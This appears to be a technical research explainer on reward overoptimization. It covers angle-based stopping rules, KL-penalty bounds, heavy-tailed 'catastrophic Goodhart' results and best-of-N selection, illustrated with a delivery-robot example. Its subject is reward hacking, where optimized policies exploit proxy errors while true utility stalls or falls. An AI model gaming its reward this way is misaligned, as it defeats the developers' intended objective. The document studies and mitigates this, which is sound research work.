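The 19.3% figure is specific to this mix of environments and proxies. Two random rewards with many entries are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the blends include many proxies that no designer would choose. One commenter in an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper called the random selection of rewards "an extremely dubious assumption" and doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through visit counts.

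Designed and learned rewards could do better or worse than random ones. A designer usually gets the main features of a task right, which reduces the angle. But a learned reward's errors are often concentrated in situations that were rare in its training data, and optimization may lead the policy into those situations. The experiment shows that random errors alone can make true reward fall, but that a fall is far from inevitable, even with proxies this crude.

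### The stopping rule

The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Take two policies, π_A and π_B, with visit counts F_A and F_B. According to Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, some reward within θ of the proxy R₁ ranks π_A above π_B if and only if

[J₁(π_B) − J₁(π_A)] / ‖F_B − F_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in moving from π_A to π_B, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy.

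To see why, let α be the angle between the step and the proxy. The left side then equals cos α · ‖R₁‖. A reward falls along the step if it makes an angle of more than 90° with it. Among all rewards within θ of the proxy, the one tilted directly away from the step makes the largest angle, α + θ. So some reward falls exactly when α + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. (The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180°, but the formula fails above 90°, where sin θ shrinks while the set of possible true rewards keeps growing.)

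The rule is to stop before the first step for which the inequality holds. Until then, no step has lowered any reward within θ of the proxy, so none has lowered the true reward. Under steepest ascent, there is also no safe way to continue, because no available direction increases proxy reward faster than the rejected step. Every other policy is therefore worse than the current one under at least one reward within θ.

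For the delivery robot, ‖R₁‖ is 2.94 and θ is 55°, which gives a threshold of about 2.41. The robot gains 2.94 per unit of distance on the first segment, so it follows that segment to the end. It would gain only 0.71 along the edge, so it stops at the end of the first segment, with a true reward of 1.86. The pseudocode printed in the paper reverses the inequality in this rule.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a method that searches all policies, not just those along one optimization path, for the one with the highest worst-case true reward, assuming the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. This amounts to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for moving at right angles to it, which grows with tan θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach but replaces the angle with the correlation between the two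 rewards under a reference policy.

### What stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in the same environments and gave it the correct angle. It prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up a lot of true reward compared with optimizing the proxy fully. The ranges below cover the two ways of varying the strength of optimization.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
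|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid, random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid, random path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The losses varied widely within each kind of environment. Some runs lost all the true reward that full optimization would have gained, while others ended up with more true reward because they stopped early.

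The rule can forgo true reward because it stops as soon as any reward within θ would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. With the same bound of 55°, the robot whose customer prefers wet parcels would stop at a true reward of 2.14, although continuing would raise it to 3. Stopping also can't correct the proxy. The original robot avoids the fall from 1.86 to 1, but it never learns to hand over every parcel, which would earn a true reward of 3.

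Even in runs where true reward would have fallen, stopping early often lost more true reward than the fall would have. According to the paper's fitted trend, stopping early in those runs gained true reward on average only if the fall would have exceeded about 0.21, the size of the fall in the delivery robot example. Most falls were smaller. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the stopping rule for cases where it is essential to avoid a fall.

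### If the bound on the angle is wrong

If the bound is too large, the rule stops too soon but true reward still doesn't fall, whereas a bound that is too small can remove the protection entirely. If the delivery robot's designer believed the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.51. The edge gains 0.71, which exceeds the threshold, so the robot would continue to the end and leave every parcel in the rain, as it would without the rule.

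Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data used to learn the reward, or by comparing the proxy with an expensive but accurate source such as expert judgment. This is difficult because the angle gives equal weight to every action in every state, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the situations they have seen.

John Wentworth raised a related objection in a reply to the authors' summary of the paper, arguing that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If a proxy were within ε of true utility everywhere, maximizing it would lose at most 2ε. In the well-known failures, the proxy stops matching true utility even roughly once behaviour changes. Wentworth's example is the British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors agreed that many such proxies seem close to the true reward only on the behaviour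 seen so far, and are far from it when measured by the angle.

This could easily mislead the delivery robot's designer. Suppose the robot has so far left 1% of parcels in the rain, kept half of the rest and handed over the other half. The proxy and the true reward then have a correlation of 0.98 over these deliveries. The correlation would equal the cosine of the angle if all three actions counted equally, so a designer who treated 0.98 as that cosine would infer an angle of about 11°, when the true angle is 55°. The rule doesn't stop at the edge for angles below 14°, so the robot would leave every parcel in the rain.

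Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy in a Mario game rewards moving right. A reward for falling into a pit would also rise at first, because moving right makes a fall more likely than pressing buttons at random does. If the rule had to protect that reward, Mario would have to stop before the first obstacle. A reply pointed out that a small enough bound on the angle excludes such perverse rewards, but the designer then needs good evidence that the angle is that small.

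The rule is more practical if the designer can improve the proxy during training. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that optimizes up to the rule's stopping point, obtains a more accurate proxy with a tighter bound, and continues from there. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bounds are always valid and shrink to zero. Each round requires the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

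### Stopping by measuring true reward

A developer who can measure true reward on some outputs doesn't need the angle to decide when to stop. True reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so watching the proxy alone isn't enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends basing the decision on a protected source of evidence about quality, separate from the score being optimized. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists early-stopping indicators among the current remedies for overoptimization, but warns that less optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

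*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* develops such a method, HedgeTune, for systems that generate several answers and choose among them by proxy reward. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to find the setting, such as the number of answers generated, at which expected true reward peaks. It avoids the pessimism of the angle rule because it is based on the true reward, whereas the angle rule allows for every reward that might be the true one.

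HedgeTune relies on the paper's theorem that true reward reverses direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. The theorem needs a further condition, because it fails if true reward repeatedly rises and falls as the proxy score increases. For example, suppose four answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻² : 10⁻⁶ : 10⁻¹². As exponential tilting gets stronger, expected true reward rises from 0.01 to above 0.8, falls below 0.2, and then rises toward 1. Stopping at the first fall would miss the higher reward beyond it, and assuming a single peak might lead a developer to stop in the wrong place.

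Some researchers would rather limit optimization in advance than look for the peak. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on the grounds that nobody can tell beforehand where more optimization becomes harmful. A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", also supports a limit by showing that a suitably limited agent can do some good. But the theorem assumes that some of the policies an agent might choose without any information about the true reward are better than others, and it leaves open how a designer would find the right limit.

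## What does a KL penalty guarantee when reward errors are bounded or light-tailed?

Besides stopping early, a developer can limit optimization with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The optimal policy under this penalty has an explicit formula, so we can calculate how much of the proxy's gain is true utility.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write E₀ for an average under the base policy π₀ and E_π for an average under a policy π. Exponential tilting defines the policy

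π_β(a) = π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(U/β)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = β ln Z + β ln(π_β(a)/π₀(a)). If we average this over any policy π and subtract the penalty, we get

E_π[U] − β · D(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · D(π‖π_β).

The last term is zero when π is π_β and lowers the total otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only optimum, and its penalized value is β ln Z. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) build their analysis in *How to post-train on a surrogate* on the same result, but their β is the inverse of the one here.

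Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy picks each action a third of the time, and the proxy reward is 0 for keeping the parcel (A), 3 for leaving it in the rain (B) and 3 for handing it over (C). At β = 3, exp(U/β) is 1 for A and about 2.72 for B and C, so its average Z is about 2.15 and the best penalized value is 3 ln 2.15, or about 2.29. The optimal policy picks A 16% of the time and B and C 42% each. Its average proxy reward is 2.53 and its penalty is 0.24.

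The formula requires Z to be finite, as *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states. Z is always finite when the proxy is bounded. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that if U stays between −B and B, tilting changes any action's probability by at most a factor of exp(2B/β). If Z is infinite, there is no optimum, because the penalized value can grow without limit. This happens when a policy applies the tilt only to outputs whose proxy reward is below some cutoff and the cutoff is raised.

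For a language model, an "action" in these formulas can be a whole answer. The only randomness in generating text is the model's own, so the divergence between two distributions of answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the new model's answers. In an environment with its own randomness, a policy can't freely change the probabilities of whole runs, because it controls only its own actions.

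### Why true utility rises or falls

Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimization. The average of any quantity f under the tilted policy is E₀[f · exp(λU)] / E₀[exp(λU)]. Differentiating this ratio with respect to λ gives

dE[f]/dλ = E[fU] − E[f] · E[U] = Cov(f, U),

where all the averages are under the current tilted policy, not the base policy.

If f is the proxy U, the rate is the variance of U, so the proxy never falls. A proxy that barely varies among the current policy's outputs changes the policy slowly, even if it ranks them perfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes a similar problem in policy-gradient training, where a reward error can slow optimization without changing the ranking of policies.

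If f is true utility V, the rate is Cov(V, U). True utility rises while this covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the same condition to find where hacking begins in one of its methods. Because U = V + X, the covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X). True utility therefore falls only if the error X tends to be higher where V is lower, strongly enough that Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V).

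For the delivery robot, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, tilting from equal probabilities keeps B and C equally likely. If A has probability p, the covariance between proxy and true reward is 6p(1 − p), which is positive at every β. Expected true reward therefore rises steadily from 1.33 toward 2 as β falls, even though the pair is hackable. Expected true reward equals 4z/(1 + 2z), where z = exp(3/β), so it is 1.69 at β = 3 and 1.95 at β = 1.

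With the robot's worse proxy, which gives 0, 4 and 3, the covariance starts at 1.22, reaches zero near β = 1.94, and is negative for every smaller β. True reward therefore peaks at 1.62 and then falls.

Optimization starts at the base policy, so with a strong penalty it changes true utility by approximately Cov₀(V, U)/β, where Cov₀ is the covariance under that policy. If the proxy and true utility are positively correlated under the base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy, optimization with a strong enough penalty improves true utility. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) relates this initial gain to the proxy's mean squared error. In the simplest case, the covariance must be positive if the error has a smaller standard deviation than true utility. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The robot's worse proxy fails it, since the standard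 deviation is 1.41 for the error and 1.25 for true reward, but true reward still rises at first.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models limits on an agent's capabilities as a KL penalty on the choice of policy, and the same reasoning helps explain why such limits can make a poor proxy useful. But a positive covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy guarantees improvement in the true reward only while the policy stays close to the base policy.

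### How much harm a bounded error can do

A KL penalty also limits the total harm, even if the error depends on true utility. The optimum's penalized value is at least that of the base policy, which pays no penalty. If the optimum is d nats from the base, its expected proxy reward must therefore have risen by at least βd. The part of that rise that isn't error is true utility, so

gain in V ≥ βd − (rise in the average error).

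When a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most d nats, its average error can't be much higher than the base policy's unless large errors are common enough under the base policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives bounds of this kind for rewards, and they also apply to errors. The main bound covers *sub-Gaussian* quantities. A quantity X is sub-Gaussian if, under the base policy, the average of exp(t(X − mean)) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of X then changes by at most σ√(2d).

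The gain in V is therefore at least βd − σ√(2d), whose minimum over d is −σ²/(2β). So true utility can't fall more than σ²/(2β) below its base value, however error and utility depend on each other. An error confined to a range of length L is sub-Gaussian with σ = L/2, so the loss is at most L²/(8β).

The robot's worse proxy has errors of 0, 3 and 0, so L is 3. At β = 3, the loss is at most 0.375, so the true reward must be at least 0.96. It is actually 1.59. When β is below about 0.84, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows a true reward of 0, the worst possible.

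This guarantee limits how much true utility can fall, but it is weakest when the penalty is small, which is when the proxy has the most influence. Proving that true utility improves requires an additional assumption about how the error relates to true utility.

### Independent normal utility and error

Suppose V and X are independent and normal under the base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2 respectively. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(λx) moves its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) states the more general rule that suitable tilts of an *exponential family* (a class of distributions that includes the normal) only shift the family's parameters.

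The variances are 1 for V, 4 for X and 5 for U. At optimization strength λ, average true utility therefore rises by λ, the average error by 4λ and the average proxy by 5λ. The KL divergence is 5λ²/2.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to λ = 2, or β = 0.5. The proxy has gained 10, of which 2 is true utility and 8 is error. By Mroueh's formula, picking the best of n outputs gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two outputs tie, so 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000.

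True utility never falls, even though four fifths of the proxy's gain is error. This is because tilting keeps V and X independent, so the covariance of V and U is always Var(V), which is 1. Optimizing true utility directly with the same β of 0.5 would also raise it by 2, but would move only 2 nats from the base. The other 8 nats of divergence only raise the error. If all 10 nats went to raising V, true utility would rise by √20, or about 4.47.

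At a KL divergence of d nats, the true gain is ρσ√(2d), where σ is now the standard deviation of V and ρ is its correlation with the proxy, about 0.45 here. With a worse proxy, the true gain still grows with d, but more slowly.

This steady growth assumes that the proxy is as informative about extremely rare answers as about common ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drop that assumption. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a developer learns about these rewards only from M pairwise comparisons. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, no policy within d nats of the base can gain more than

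σ√(2 · min{d, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1%, the second term in the minimum is about 6.4 nats. Increasing the divergence beyond that can't raise the limit on true reward, though it can still raise the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted form using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on that model's preferences. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This fit supports the square-root growth and the dependence on data, but the experiment didn't test whether the errors were independent of true reward.

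### Theorem 4 of *Catastrophic Goodhart*

The normal example is a special case of what Kwa and colleagues set out to prove in Theorem 4. According to the theorem, if U = X + V, where X and V are both light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected true utility of the optimal policy tends to infinity as β approaches 0.

The result requires the error X to be independent of true utility V, an assumption the paper gives elsewhere but omits from the formal statement. For example, if V is standard normal and X = −2V, both are light-tailed and U = X + V = −V is continuous, but optimizing U drives V toward minus infinity. "Unbounded" must also mean that V has no upper bound, since having no lower bound isn't enough.

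The printed proof has a further problem. It splits outcomes at the median of U under the optimal policy and uses the inequality

E[V] ≥ ½ E[V | U below the median] + ½ E[V].

This is correct under independence, because a higher V makes a high U more likely. But the proof then lets β approach 0 and assumes the last term is infinite, which is what it was supposed to prove. Rearranged, the inequality means only that average true utility is at least as high as it is among outcomes below the median.

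There is a short proof if V and X are independent and the base averages of exp(tV) and exp(tX) are finite for every t > 0. Since exp((v + x)/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(x/β), the tilt separates into one factor for V and one for X. V therefore has the same distribution under the optimal policy as if the optimizer had maximized V alone with the same β.

1. Apply the formula for the optimum's penalized value to V alone. The expected V, minus β times the divergence of V's distribution from its base distribution, equals β ln E₀[exp(V/β)]. The divergence can't be negative, so E[V] ≥ β ln E₀[exp(V/β)].
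2. Choose any level M. Outcomes with V above M contribute at least exp(M/β) · P₀(V > M) to the average of exp(V/β), where P₀ is the probability under the base policy. Therefore E[V] ≥ M + β ln P₀(V > M).
3. As β approaches 0, the last term vanishes, so expected true utility eventually exceeds any number below M. Since V has no upper bound, M can be as large as we like.

For a standard normal V and M = 3, the probability of exceeding M is about 0.00135, so the bound guarantees a true utility of at least 2.3 at β = 0.1. The exact value is 10. If V has an upper limit, the same argument shows that true utility approaches that limit.

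If the error X is independent of true utility V, optimizing the proxy V + X at a given β yields no less true utility than optimizing V directly, but it moves the policy further from the base. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a way to analyze the case without independence. Suppose the reward changes gradually from V to V + X, as V + tX with t rising from 0 to 1. The optimal policy's expected true utility then changes at a rate of Cov(V, X)/β, where the covariance is taken under that policy. The proxy can therefore lower true utility only if the error and true utility are negatively correlated under some of the policies along this path.

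### Errors with exponential tails

The short proof assumes that all exponential averages of the error are finite, which is a stronger condition than light tails. For example, an error with an exponential tail is light-tailed, but some of its exponential averages are infinite.

Suppose that, under the base policy, true utility V is standard normal and the error X is independent of V and exponentially distributed with mean 1. The base average of exp(λX) is 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1, so by the tilting formula an optimum exists only for β > 1. At that optimum, average true utility rises by 1/β and the average error rises from 1 to β/(β − 1).

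| β | Gain in true utility | Rise in average error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 96 |

As β falls toward 1, the proxy grows without limit, but the gain in true utility approaches only 1. True utility never declines, so this isn't overoptimization, but almost all of the additional optimization is wasted.

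This happens because the average error can now grow in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root. At large divergences, each additional nat allows about one more unit of error. A penalty β above 1 per nat eventually outweighs the added error, but at β = 1 or below, a policy can raise its penalized value indefinitely by increasing the error alone, leaving true utility at its base level. The theorem's limit as β approaches 0 is therefore undefined, even though this example has independent, light-tailed variables, an unbounded V and a continuous U.

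More generally, if the error's tail shrinks like e⁻ᵃˣ and true utility V is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain in true utility approaches aσ², so a faster-shrinking error tail allows a larger gain. If V instead has an exponential tail that shrinks more slowly than the error's, true utility grows without limit as β approaches the smallest value that permits an optimum, while the average error stays finite.

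The average true utility of outputs also approaches 1 if a developer drops the KL penalty and instead accepts any output whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, then raises t. For V = v below t, the chance that the error is large enough is e^(v−t), so the accepted outputs are weighted by eᵛ, which is the tilt with λ = 1. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 6 guarantees unlimited true utility for this kind of threshold, but it excludes exponential tails. It requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to approach zero, and for this error the ratio is always about 0.37.

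In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit for best-of-N selection, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They assume true utility, V, is bounded and independent of the error. With normal errors, the expected true utility of the selected output approaches the maximum of V as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, it levels off at the average of V weighted by exp(V/b), where b is the scale of the error.

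For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and b is 1. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, from about 0.11 to about 0.30. Best-of-N's accuracy therefore levels off at about 23%, however many answers it generates. In simulations with up to 512 outputs, Gui and colleagues found that true utility kept rising under normal errors and showed no statistically clear decline under Laplace errors.

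Best-of-N needs a stronger condition than the KL penalty to ensure that true utility never falls as optimization increases. With independent errors, the true utility of the KL-penalized optimum never falls as β decreases, whatever the error's distribution, as long as the optimum exists. Gui and colleagues prove the same for best-of-N as N increases when the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. They also prove that for any other density that is positive everywhere and sufficiently smooth, average true utility can fall as the proxy reward rises over some range.

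Capping the error ensures that an optimal policy exists for every β, but it may make little practical difference. If the exponential error can't exceed 100, the theorem's conclusion holds, and true utility rises without limit as β approaches 0. However, gaining 1 unit of true utility requires about 46 nats of KL divergence, and gaining 2 requires about 100, compared with 0.5 and 2 nats when optimizing true utility directly. To get past the gain of 1, the policy must first concentrate on outputs with errors near 100, which have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base policy. A developer would see true utility plateau, as it does with an unlimited error, long before the policy reached those outputs.

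Exponential tails are the boundary case. If U has a heavier tail, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β, so no KL penalty has an optimum. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the proxy can then grow without bound even within a small KL limit.

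## Why does a KL penalty fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

A policy can raise its average reward by making its ordinary outputs slightly better, or by producing a few outputs with enormous rewards slightly more often. If a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the second method requires almost no KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove this first for distributions of rewards, then for language-model policies and finally for true utility.

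### A large gain for almost no divergence

Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any target mean M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and the average among rewards above a threshold t is 1.5t. The table gives four ways to raise the overall average by about 15. Each moves some probability from below a threshold to above it and keeps the relative probabilities within each side unchanged.

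| Threshold | Base probability above it | New probability above it | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 |

If a reward is a thousand times larger, the policy can produce it a thousand times less often for the same increase in average reward. The larger reward is also rarer under the base policy, but that rarity affects the KL divergence only through its logarithm, which grows slowly.

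The general proof uses the same construction.

1. Shift the rewards so that Q has mean zero, and pick a number c above M. For a threshold t above c, rescale the probabilities above t so that they add up to c/t, and those below t so that they add up to 1 − c/t.
2. This moves a probability of nearly c/t from rewards that average less than zero to rewards that average more than t. The mean therefore rises by at least c − t · Q(reward > t). Because Q has a finite mean, the last term vanishes as t grows, so the mean eventually exceeds M.
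3. Apart from a term that vanishes, the divergence is at most (c/t) · ln(1/Q(reward > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, Q(reward > t) eventually exceeds e⁻ᵃᵗ for every positive a. The logarithm is then below at, and the bound is below ca. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

The last step fails for light tails. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm equals t, so the bound stays at c however high the threshold. Putting 1% of the probability above 1,000 then adds 10 to the average and requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats, while putting 0.001% above 1,000,000 adds 10 and requires 10 nats. With a normal distribution the logarithm grows like t², so getting the same increase from rarer, larger rewards requires more KL divergence.

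### From rewards to language-model policies

Theorem 1 assumes we can choose any distribution of rewards, but a language model affects its reward only through the tokens it chooses. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies in environments where each action leads to exactly one next state and the total reward depends only on the final state. Text generation has both properties, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and a reward model scores the finished answer. If the rewards of the base policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every M and every ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and an average KL divergence from the base policy below ε per token.

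To prove this, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor from Theorem 1 that depends only on the text's reward. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the old and new distributions of texts equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of rewards. Kwa and colleagues then build a policy that produces the new distribution by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, conditional on the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a text is the text's new probability, and the small divergence between the distributions of texts is, as before, the sum of the divergences at each token.

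Suppose the new policy writes a certain bizarre text once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves like the base model. The text's first token becomes only slightly more likely than before. But once an answer has begun with enough of the text, the policy almost always finishes it, even where the base model almost never would. The average divergence is small because the policy behaves very differently from the base model only after beginnings that it rarely writes.

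The construction can fail when the condition on transitions is not met. A gambler who buys lottery tickets may have heavy-tailed returns, for example, but no policy can make a ticket more likely to win. An agent acting in the real world falls between the gambler and the language model, because it controls only some of the events that lead to extreme rewards.

### What happens to true utility

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light tails. If V is light-tailed and a policy is within d nats of the base, the policy's average V is bounded, and it approaches the base average as d goes to zero. The upper bound follows from the formula for the best penalized value in the previous section. For any β,

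E_π[V] ≤ βd + β ln E₀[exp(V/β)].

If V is light-tailed, the right side is finite for large enough β. Its last term approaches the base average as β grows, so we can bring the whole bound as close to that average as we like by choosing a large β and then a small enough d.

Corollary 1 follows from Theorems 2 and 3. If true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. For example, suppose true utility V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have the power-law distribution from the table. Putting 0.001% of probability on errors above a million raises the average proxy reward by about 15. The divergence is 0.0003 nats, which limits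 the rise in average true utility to about 0.024.

These results don't require independence, because a policy this close to the base policy can't have a much higher average of any light-tailed quantity, however that quantity is related to the error.

Theorem 2 also needs a condition on the lower tail of true utility. The paper defines heavy tails only for large positive values, and a quantity with a light upper tail may still have a heavy lower one. Suppose the error X follows the same power law and V = −X/2, so that the outputs the proxy overrates most are also the most harmful. True utility is never positive, but its lower tail is heavy. Putting 0.001% of probability on errors above a million raises the proxy by 7.5 and lowers true utility by 7.5, again with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The corollary's "no higher than" is therefore right, but true utility can end up far lower.

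If utility V also has a heavy upper tail, a small KL divergence implies nothing about either utility or error. In the discussion of Kwa's 2024 forum post on these results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa told a reader that utility and error could each go to infinity, stay finite or fail to converge, "any of these with arbitrarily low KL divergence".

A reader of an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), objected to the word "catastrophic". The reader argued that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe, and that a developer might take the result as proof that optimization does no harm. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a second task completely loses the first, and that a model no better aligned than its base model would be a bad outcome for its developer. The reader's worry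 about developers is reasonable, because the example with V = −X/2 shows that the corollary doesn't guarantee optimization is harmless.

### Accepting any output above a threshold

The 2023 post modelled optimization with the rising threshold from the previous section, accepting any output with U of at least t. Kwa and colleagues include the post's results as Theorems 5 and 6 to show that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. Both theorems require V and X to be independent.

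Theorem 5 has three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that for two independent copies of X, the chance that their sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that one copy does, approaches 2. A large sum is then almost always due to one large term.
- V has a much lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

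Under these conditions, the average V of accepted outputs approaches the average V of all outputs as t goes to infinity.

An output with true utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so acceptance multiplies the probability of v by P(X > t − v). With a power-law error, this factor hardly depends on v when t is large. An output with V = 2 is about 13% more likely to pass than one with V = −2 at t = 100, and about 1% more likely at t = 1,000. With a standard normal error and t = 10, the output with V = 2 is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely to pass as the one with V = −2.

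The proof makes this precise by dividing the values of V into four ranges. In a slowly widening range around zero, the factor is almost constant, so selection leaves the distribution of V nearly unchanged. Very negative values are too rare to matter. Values near or above t are also too rare, because V's tail is much lighter than the error's. In the remaining range, V and X would both have to be fairly large for their sum to reach t, which is much less likely than one very large error when errors are subexponential.

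Accepted outputs can still be better than average at moderate thresholds. If V is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is x⁻³, the average V of accepted outputs is as follows.

| Threshold t | Average V |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

True utility peaks near t = 3 and then declines to the base average of 0. This is overoptimization, even though V and X are independent. If the error is standard normal instead, the average V is about 5.1 at t = 10 and about 50 at t = 100.

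Theorem 6 covers errors such as normally distributed ones. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero and V has a finite mean but no upper bound, the average V of accepted outputs goes to infinity, even if V is heavy-tailed. The proof compares, for any level c, outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. Outputs in the first group are accepted only if their error exceeds t − c, while any error above t − c − 1 is enough for the second group. By assumption, the first event becomes negligibly rare compared with the second as t grows, so nearly all accepted outputs eventually have V above c.

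*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses contour plots to explain why exponential tails are again the boundary case. Suppose an accepted output needs V + X = 100. If both tails shrink like exp(−x²/2), getting 50 from each is improbable by 2,500 nats, compared with 5,000 for getting all 100 from one of them, so accepted outputs contain some of both. If the tails shrink like exp(−√x), the even split is improbable by about 14 nats, compared with only 10 for getting all 100 from one. Almost all of the total then comes from one quantity, which is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

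If the error is independent of true utility V, the accepted outputs in this model have at least the average V of all outputs, because for any fixed error, an output passes if its V is high enough. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the appendix to the 2023 post, proves this and then drops the independence assumption. It constructs an evaluator whose error averages zero at every level of V, but whose highest-rated outputs are worse than random ones.

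Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection with N up to 65,536, again with independent V and X. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X whenever X's was finite, so most of the proxy's variation came from true utility. With normal errors, true utility kept rising as N grew. They also tested three heavy-tailed error distributions, one lognormal and two Student-t, each with two distributions of V. In five of these six combinations, true utility rose at first and began to fall at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger N. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that their mean is infinite, selection barely raised true utility at any N.

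### No best policy at any β

As the previous section noted, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any β if the proxy is heavy-tailed. In the power-law example with β = 10,000, errors above a million still give a net gain of about 12, and errors above a billion bring it back to almost 15. Raising β in response to reward hacking therefore changes which policies score well at a given error size, but can't make the objective bounded.

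There is also no optimal policy, so we can't say that the optimal policy is bad. Kwa and colleagues describe the policies of Corollary 1 as "just one family of high-performing policies", and think it more likely that in practice proxy reward and divergence would both go to infinity, possibly along with true utility.

The normal example supports them when V and X are independent and β is fixed. Raising average V by λ raises the proxy by λ and increases the KL divergence by λ²/2 nats, so the best choice is λ = 1/β, which adds 1/(2β) to the objective. Producing extreme errors slightly more often adds a separate gain. However a policy changes the errors, it scores higher if it also raises average V by 1/β, so the objective favours policies with better true utility than the base policy.

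If the divergence is capped, however, Kwa and colleagues think true utility would probably end up near its base value. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe each hack is. To raise the proxy further without more divergence, it must make the hacks more severe and reduce divergence elsewhere, by hacking less often or lowering quality. When hacks already bring in enormous rewards, lowering quality a little reduces the proxy much less than hacking less often does.

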